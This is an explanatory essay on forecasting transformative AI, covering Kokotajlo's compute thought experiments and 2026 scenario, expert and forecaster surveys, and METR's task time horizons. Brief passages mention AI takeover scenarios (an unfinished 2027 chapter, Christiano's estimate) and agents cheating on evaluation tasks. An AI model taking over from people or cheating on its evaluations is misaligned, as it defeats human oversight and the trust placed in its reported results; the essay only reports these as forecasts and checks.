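Cotra asked how much compute a transformative system would need. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo instead fixed the amount of compute and asked what people could build with it. Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training, was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten, so twelve OOMs are a factor of a trillion.

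In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have until the end of 2020 to use them, with only the ideas they actually had in those years. DeepMind spends 10³⁵ FLOP on its StarCraft system instead of 10²³. The larger figure is roughly the median of Cotra's distribution for R(2020), the compute a transformative model would have required with 2020 methods. The probability that anybody in this world builds transformative AI is therefore the probability that R(2020) is 10³⁵ FLOP or less.

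### Five imagined systems

OmegaStar would be a version of AlphaStar ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. (The real AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses.) Developers would train it on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, having it play each game as much as AlphaStar played StarCraft, hoping it would learn general skills instead of 30,000 separate ones. Kokotajlo estimated that this would take 10³⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute budget. Developers could use the rest for predicting text, images and video, and for chatting with billions of people.

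Amp(GPT-7) starts from a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, over half a million times as many as GPT-3. People write a library of prompts, each of which gets the model to do one job, and chain them into what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies. A fact-checking bureaucracy would extract the claims from each paragraph of an article, write search queries for each claim and compare the results with it. An article-writing bureaucracy could then call the fact-checker. This is close to the amplification step in Christiano's IDA. Developers would run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copy and vary the best, and repeat for 50,000 generations. At 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a call, the total is

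5 × 10⁴ × 5 × 10⁴ × 10⁸ × 6 × 10¹⁷ = 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP

which is slightly over budget. A commenter noted that the sum allows one token per call, and a useful call needs many more.

Crystal Nights, named after a short story, reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's figure for evolution was 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the designers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo thought they might manage it by starting with large-brained land animals, making big brains easy to sustain, and rewarding intelligence directly. For instance, monoliths could feed creatures that solve puzzles.

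For Neuromorph, researchers scan a human brain, simulate it as closely as the scan allows, and fill in the missing details at random within what is biologically plausible. One simulated year takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so they can run 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, adjusting the simulation each time.

Skunkworks is a design tool that would use a million times more compute than current software to simulate each engineering design, and would evolve the design through 1,000 generations of 1,000 variants. NASA had already flown antennas designed by evolutionary search. In tests, a pair of them reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a pair of conventional ones. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that Skunkworks would be a big deal.

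He put the probability of transformative AI appearing in this world at 90 percent, and said he would have put it at 99 percent if he had relied only on his own reasoning. Cotra's distribution implied about 50 percent. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on the brain's computing power, gave 65 percent.

Alignment researchers would have to study something different in each of these five cases. A bureaucracy might pass along its goals and plans in text that people can read, while a creature bred in Crystal Nights would have drives that nobody chose. Kokotajlo's probability is high partly because any one of the five would be enough, which also means that it does little to help researchers choose which to study.

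### From twelve orders of magnitude to the next six

Kokotajlo argued that anyone who thinks 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough should also become more confident that smaller amounts would be, including those within reach. He did not expect developers to get a trillion times more compute any time soon.

Suppose a reader accepts the rest of Cotra's model but gives an 80 percent chance, rather than 50, that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. If the reader spreads the extra 30 percentage points in proportion to the probability already below that mark, every probability there grows by a factor of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The forecast probability by shortly after 2040 rises from Cotra's 30 percent to 48 percent, so the median moves from about 2050 to about 2040. Similarly, a reader who had given 15 percent to a requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP or less, six orders of magnitude above GPT-3, would now give it 24 percent.

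Shimi reviewed the post with Collman and Perret. They thought its argument depended on a trillionfold increase in compute arriving soon, and Kokotajlo corrected them. Shimi still wasn't persuaded, and asked why learning a way to do something for a trillion dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be done for a million. Kokotajlo compared this to estimating how much steel a local bridge will need. Someone who has no idea, and then learns that the world's longest bridge took 450,000 tons, should drop the larger guesses and consider all the smaller ones more likely.

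Spreading the lost probability in proportion is right only if the evidence bears equally on all the remaining guesses. A commenter showed this with two coin tosses. The score is 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails, so the probabilities are 50, 25 and 25 percent. Seeing that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3. Spreading the lost 25 points in proportion gives 67 and 33 percent, but the correct answer is 50 and 50, because the second coin has no bearing on the first. Similarly, someone who thinks that cheap transformative AI depends on a lucky discovery learns nothing about that discovery from OmegaStar.

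Kokotajlo also argued from the shape of the distribution. Someone who gives 80 percent to the first twelve orders of magnitude of added compute but only 20 percent to the first six puts 60 points on the second six. He thought this was overconfident, since it makes eleven much more likely than thirteen when nobody knows enough to tell them apart. But a bell curve centered on nine, with a standard deviation of about three and a half, fits those numbers and makes eleven only about 1.6 times as likely as thirteen. The thought experiment is a good reason to lower the top of the distribution, but it is much weaker evidence about the bottom, where the near-term probability is.

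Kokotajlo thought the first six orders of magnitude deserved about as much probability as the second six, or about 45 percent each on his figures. By the effective-compute estimate in the previous section, the largest training runs of 2026 have roughly covered the first six, but the economy has not been transformed. This counts somewhat against his view, although the estimate is rough and his imaginary researchers had several years to work with their compute. Redwood Research's later piece *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers what another six orders would bring, because its author expects about that much progress in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company.

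### Whether the designs would work

One reviewer on LessWrong liked the question but thought the examples were chosen to sound big. The reviewer objected that they describe the inputs and leave readers to assume impressive results. Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to the claim that more compute would help engineering simulations. Kokotajlo conceded that he had mostly left out the argument that the systems would be transformative, because he was short of space and uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. That unease was also why he wrote about twelve orders of magnitude and not six. He had hoped that critics would explain why particular designs would fail.

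An aerospace engineer wrote that a lack of good experimental data limited his work on many problems, such as how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, and that faster computers don't supply that data. Rohin Shah questioned Neuromorph by asking why nobody had done the same for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's own figures, running 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a simulated day each would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $3 of computing. Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably harder per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually and a human's can't. Shah pointed out that even if they were a hundred times harder, the run would cost $300. He expected Neuromorph's builders to find dozens of unspecified details, such as how to connect the neurons and how to feed in inputs, and to run out of compute searching through them. Kokotajlo already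 considered Neuromorph the weakest of the five projects, though he still gave it better than even odds.

Kokotajlo later listed ways that twelve orders of magnitude more compute might not be enough, mainly that scaling laws could break. He gave about a 20 percent chance that they would break within the first six orders, in which case Amp(GPT-7) probably wouldn't work.

Shah also had a more general reason for doubt. Engineers' designs usually aren't much better than evolution's, and evolving the brain took far more than 10³⁵ FLOP.

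### What birds suggest about brains

Kokotajlo had addressed arguments of this kind six weeks earlier, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). People often reason that the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood, so AI that matches it must be far off. He asked what the brain would look like if transformative AI were easy to build and needed only a simple network ten times the brain's size. He thought it would look the same. A brain ten times larger would burn ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, so evolution would favor clever, compact circuits anyway. It would also build in instincts, because animals that spend longer learning are more likely to be eaten before they finish, and because an animal has to want to reproduce.

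In terms of probability, evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If

P(complex brain | AI is easy) ≈ P(complex brain | AI is hard)

then the brain's complexity should hardly move anyone in either direction.

Kokotajlo's precedent was powered flight. In the 1890s, a skeptic could have listed many things birds did that nobody understood, such as soaring without flapping. Kokotajlo guessed that what mattered was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, then had an assistant collect data on historical engines. The ratio rose steadily, and the Wright brothers flew at about the time it reached that of bird muscle. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* puts more weight on insight, since the Wrights studied birds, worked out simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. Kokotajlo thought insight determined who invented the airplane, while engines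 determined the decade in which it was invented. With engines a hundred times better, he argued, even a crude design would fly. Likewise, a larger network and longer training make it easier to find a design that works, though they won't fix a design that doesn't work.

Kokotajlo rightly called this weak evidence. It is one case, and he wanted a proper survey of inventions that have a counterpart in nature. Also, mechanics explains why an airplane needs a certain amount of power for its weight, whereas the scaling laws for neural networks predict only an error rate.

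The post is more useful as a test of skeptics' arguments. Someone who points to a feature of the brain that AI lacks has to show that transformative AI needs it, and that researchers won't find it soon after networks reach brain size. Kokotajlo thought that learning from as little data as people do, which Cotra had already stressed, might meet both conditions, because an AI that learned slowly might not master running a company before the world changed, and decades of research had not closed the gap. He still didn't accept the argument, because someone in 1895 could have made an equally good one about the energy efficiency of birds, which airplanes turned out not to need.

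### A history written one year at a time

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about how AI would develop from 2022. He wrote it for a workshop where, according to *Vignettes workshop* (2021), people were to write future histories, criticize the implausible parts of each other's, and revise them. He wrote 2022 first, then wrote 2023 taking 2022 as given, and so on. Most storytellers arrange events to reach an ending they already know, but working forward forced him to ask at each step what would really happen next. He often had to settle for something implausible because he couldn't think of anything better.

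Detail is dangerous in a story like this because it makes the story more vivid but less likely to be true as a whole. If ten independent claims each have an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 11 percent. Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge quickly from his account, and he asked anyone who criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

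Jonny Spicer scored the first three years of the forecast in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). His yearly counts add up to 19 of 35 claims right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The fully right share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. He spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists further misses, including one from the 2025 chapter.

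| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large language models into chatbots, which people pay for because they are fun | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and people soon used it for work as well |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | Spicer ranks this among the most impressive claims |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Close: Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
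| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbot use grows more slowly | Wrong |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong: three of seven new plants could make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced |
| 2024 | The US and China are in a chip battle, with export controls | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | This happened in late 2022 |
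| 2025 | Developers run models for longer before they answer, instead of making them bigger | Broadly right, from 2024 |
| 2025 | Training a giant model takes a tenth of the compute it took in 2020 | Too cautious: Epoch's rate of 3.0 a year implies about 1/240 |
| 2026 | Assistants do useful economic work, thanks to training on many games | The assistants came, but by another route |

Most of the timing errors were in placing things later than they happened. In the 2026 chapter, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, but ChatGPT had its first 100 million users by early 2023. The error on training efficiency goes back to Cotra's trends, which Kokotajlo used as his starting point. He expected near-term progress to be about 50 percent faster than she did, which was still too slow. There were exceptions, such as the public models of December 2022, which he admitted he had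 expected to be somewhat better than they were.

The story correctly predicted the broad type of system but got some of the mechanism wrong. An alignment researcher who trusted it in 2021 would have studied language models that developers fine-tune into assistants and that do some of their thinking in text. That was good guidance when GPT-3 was the state of the art. But Kokotajlo expected the thinking to happen in bureaucracies of many model calls, and in his chapter on 2024, models that write notes to themselves tend to drift into gibberish. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was instead a single model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers.

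He was further off on games. In the story, developers turn language models into capable agents by training them on Diplomacy and then on many video games, much like OmegaStar. When Spicer's evaluation came out, Kokotajlo said the main thing he would change was the emphasis on games, both as a product and as training. Models have instead become better at games as their general ability has improved. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, and its Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours of play, both without special training for the game.

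Kokotajlo's predictions about society were less accurate than his technical ones. He expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided among rival censorship regimes, including a separate set of services built by Mormons. The surge did not happen, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and neither did the Mormon internet. Kokotajlo cited Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's launch of Truth Social as partial vindication but conceded that many people on the left had stayed on Twitter.

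It is hard to know how much credit the method deserves. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the story was about right when he posted it, and he described his approach as fairly basic extrapolation about things few others were watching. A well-informed person might have done as well with a list of predictions. Nobody seems to have answered his challenge with a rival story in 2021, so there is none to compare his with.

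Kokotajlo never published the most important part of the story, the 2027 chapter. His median date for AGI in 2021 was about 2029, and in his unfinished draft of the chapter, AI systems take over from people. He stopped because he found the takeover confusing to write. He later worried that readers who expected AGI to be decades away had accepted the chapters up to 2026 without noticing how close those chapters came to AI that could speed up its own development. His good record on chatbots and training runs is only weak evidence for what he thought would come next, which he and several co-authors set out four years later in AI 2027.

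## Asking experts and forecasters for a date

Kokotajlo's story was one person's judgment, and readers could argue with any step of it. Survey organizers instead ask hundreds or thousands of people the same question and combine the answers into a single date, usually without knowing how each person reached their answer. The result depends on who answers, how the organizers word the milestone, whether they ask for a year or a probability, and how they average the answers.

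### Who answers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which drew replies from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the team wrote to about 20,000 authors and 15 percent took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to accept, and the team paid participants to attract those with little interest in the subject.

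Some groups still replied less often than others. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84 percent as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

Older surveys had less representative samples. Of the 170 people who answered a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most cited AI researchers, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). People who attend an AGI conference presumably already think AGI is worth working on.

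The same difficulty affects polls of AI company staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 percent of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The staff know more about where the technology is heading, but some of them took the job because they already expected fast progress. The two percentages don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

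### From replies to the year 2047

For the main question in the 2023 survey, Grace's team defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Each of the 1,714 people who got this question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them saw fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and supplied the years. The others saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. The team then fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with a long tail into the future, to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

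F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the milestone comes within t years, and n is the number of people. F(t) reaches 50 percent at 24 years, which gives a date of 2047.

The year 2047, often called the median forecast, is when the respondents' average probability of human-level AI reaches 50 percent, which is not quite the same as the median respondent's date. Suppose three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 90, 40 and 20 percent. Their average is 50 percent, so the combined date is 2040, although two of the three think it will probably come later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that fitting curves to the answers and combining those curves both require judgment.

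The format of the question strongly affected the answers. People who supplied years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, in 2040, while people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The two groups were random halves of the same population. The 2047 estimate gives both formats equal weight, though nobody knows which is more accurate.

Comparisons over time are safer, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost the same. The combined date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. A separate survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060. So the date barely changed for six years, then became 13 years earlier in a single year, just after the release of ChatGPT. Over that same year, the dates for 32 specific tasks became only one year earlier on average. Respondents expected most of those tasks within a decade, so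 the dates had less room to move, but respondents seem to have changed their general outlook more than their view of any particular skill.

### Every task and every job

Another 774 respondents estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined estimate was 2116.

This is very hard to reconcile with 2047. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Both questions told respondents to ignore adoption, so slow adoption by businesses, which Sarma and colleagues blamed for part of the gap, shouldn't affect the answers. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may have ignored this instruction. They also suggest other possible explanations, such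 as that the word "occupation" makes people think of physical work.

The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon at work probably brings more obstacles to mind than thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

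The gap of more than sixty years between the answers about tasks and occupations appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it isn't a fluke. It suggests that most researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked, with small cues affecting the result. The team also asked respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from those estimates gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the answer about tasks. The answers about tasks and occupations differ less in their early dates, with a 10 percent chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. The survey is therefore more useful to someone preparing for early arrival than to someone who wants a central estimate.

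AI Impacts asked researchers its questions again in December 2024 and presents the 1,580 replies in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its FAQ describes such forecasts as rough estimates, with little reason to think they are highly reliable.

### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so it can see who changes their mind. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates for AGI that panelists gave when surveyed in April and May 2026.

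To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the results instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which might not happen until some years later.

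The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median date was 2047.

News reports tend to drop the condition, and it matters. An 80 percent chance of AGI this century and a 50 percent chance of its coming by 2050 if it comes at all make

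0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or a 40 percent chance by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50 percent only when the conditional one reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the 50 percent and 75 percent marks, so around 2057. (This multiplies medians from separate questions, so it is only a rough guide.)

Oddly, the panel's date is later than the 2047 in Grace's survey. It should have been much earlier, because the panel's milestone leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, and the panelists had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. They had to allow for commercial release, but that would hardly account for the difference. Evidently the choice of respondents and the form of the question can affect the date more than a large difference in definition.

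In the same round, experts also gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society will match or exceed that of agriculture, enough to make it transformative on Karnofsky's definition. Yet the panel's AGI forecasts imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The experts may think AI can transform the world without meeting the AGI definition, or they may have answered each question separately without comparing the results.

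Strictly, the AGI question was whether more than half the panelists would agree that AGI exists. This saves the Forecasting Research Institute from ruling on a contested definition, but panelists have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. The panel is also due to run for only three years, so it may not exist on most of the dates in question. The institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, because it had presented the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario as the scenario's probability. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose a scenario may think its probability is much higher or lower than 25 percent.

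*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Recruiting more experts gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement or the uncertainty.

### Forecasting sites and markets

On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it as news arrives. The site combines the forecasts and later scores them against criteria written in advance. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability.

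Prediction markets and forecasting platforms give earlier dates than the surveys. Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s, and report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI fell from about fifty years away to about five, counting from 2025. Part of the difference is that a survey from 2023 can't reflect what happened in 2024. But people also choose which questions to forecast, and those who choose AGI questions may be more impressed by AI than most. Betting money doesn't correct for this when the dates are distant, since someone who bets correctly on 2050 has to wait decades for the payout.

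Even the panel's 2026 dates may already be outdated. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected forecasts that people revised in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics.

### How the forecasters have done

Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of AGI itself. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 older predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that experts had done no better than the public, a result that Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* mentioned when Grace's survey appeared. But at that point every prediction had either failed or not yet reached its date. The result is a good reason to distrust expert status in this area,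 but it can't show that one group's remaining predictions are worse than another's.

Forecasts of nearer milestones can be scored properly, and until recently the results were respectable. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the experts' overall pace "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 points too low.

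In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found a much more lopsided pattern. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of results with forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
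| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
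| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were already higher than most people's. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. He thought company leaders were a little too optimistic, but that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, though *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, an estimate later revised to 75 percent.

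The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. As late as summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters put the chance of it happening that year at 5 percent, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well for elections or economics keep underestimating how fast AI will progress.

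Todd traces his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees only a two-point gain will expect the next gain to be small too.

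### From eighteen months to thirty years

Todd's results are some evidence that 2050 is far too late, but they contain less independent evidence than the table suggests. Faster general progress in AI raises scores in mathematics and programming, lengthens the tasks that AI can finish and brings in revenue, so a forecaster who misjudged that one trend would get all of these wrong together. Similarly, when an event happens that one forecaster gave a 5 percent chance and another gave 50 percent, it favors the second forecaster by a factor of ten, but showing that the first is badly calibrated would take many unrelated questions.

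The measures are also weighted toward the skills at which AI has improved fastest. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The panel's AGI milestone covers every non-physical occupation, so one persistent weakness could delay it for years after AI had mastered mathematics. Forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks could still predict the automation of the last few jobs too early.

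Some bold forecasts have also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* marks one by Aidan McLau as false. He gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI published its solution about nine months after his deadline, which fits Todd's rule for company leaders fairly well. The leaders' largest claims are harder to score. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That deadline has not passed, and when it does, people will disagree about whether AI meets the "almost" in his prediction.

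The ranking of groups may not last either. In spring 2026, the panel estimated when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. Superforecasters said 2028, two years earlier than the experts. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact more than the experts had, so the group Todd found slowest seems to have been correcting itself.

### What kind of machine people had in mind

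An alignment researcher could learn little about what to study from even a perfectly accurate median. Of three panelists who answer 2047, one may be imagining a much larger language model, another a system that learns by trial and error in simulated worlds, and the third thousands of specialized programs working together. All three systems could meet the AGI definition, which covers performance, price and availability but not how developers train the system or whether it pursues its own goals.

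In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of 25 leading researchers interviewed in 2025 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. If they are right, a system could meet the performance standard long before it became available and the panel could count it as AGI. Safety researchers would need to worry about it from the date it met the standard.

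The interviewers learned this by asking about more than a date, as Grace's team also did to some extent. Grace's team presented respondents with the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right, but gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and 60 percent within thirty years. These last two estimates are more useful for alignment than the 2047 date because they concern how long people would have to study human-level systems before facing much stronger ones.

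Karger and colleagues also collected 1.7 million words of explanation from their panelists, who described what they thought would speed AI up or hold it back. Sorting such explanations by forecast date could show which systems people expect. Organizers could also ask directly, for example, how likely it is that developers will have trained the first AGI mainly by trial and error if it arrives by 2035, and then ask the same about 2055. They would have to keep each person's date together with that person's description of the system. If everyone who expects AGI by 2035 is thinking of language models and everyone who expects it in 2060 is thinking of something else, averaging the dates and descriptions separately would produce a combination that nobody forecast.

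## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Forecasters can avoid some of this vagueness by starting from AI systems that already exist. METR, where Cotra now works, gives AI systems tasks that people have also done, and compares the systems' success with the time the people needed. Newer models can complete tasks that take people longer, and forecasters extend that trend to estimate when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month or a year.

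*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In a post announcing the paper, METR (2025) explained that it measures length because AI agents, models that can act by running programs and using other tools, seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than doing single steps.

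### From a timed task to a horizon

The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, according to The Decoder, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours.

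To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR has no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate. The professionals start with no knowledge of the project, and someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

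The AI agent gets the same instructions and generally the same tools. METR runs it six to eight times on each task, a program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The time the agent takes doesn't count toward its horizon. The agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it works for two hours.

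METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

logit p = a − b log₂(t)

Here p is a model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and logit p is ln[p / (1 − p)], which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A more capable model has a higher a. The slope b is how much the logit falls each time the task length doubles.

At p = 0.5 the logit is ln 1, or 0, so log₂(t) = a/b and

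t₅₀ = 2^(a/b)

At p = 0.8 the logit is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives

t₈₀ = 2^((a − 1.39)/b) = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/b)

For a model with a = 2.95 and b = 0.5, the 50% horizon is about 60 minutes and the 80% horizon is 9 minutes. If its success rate fell more steeply with task length, with b = 1 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 23 minutes.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated runs were independent, all of a system's runs on a given task should agree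 about 60 percent of the time, but they agreed 83 percent of the time. An employer who knew which tasks a model could do would therefore get much better than 50 percent reliability, but the horizon does not identify those tasks.

### Seven months, or four, or three

In the original paper, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour.

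In January 2026 METR revised the test, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling times on the two versions:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row could hardly have changed much, because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The other rows changed mainly because models METR had already tested did better or worse on the new set of tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57 and 35 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. The estimated doubling time therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on progress in AI. METR thinks the new tasks are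 better overall but admits they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

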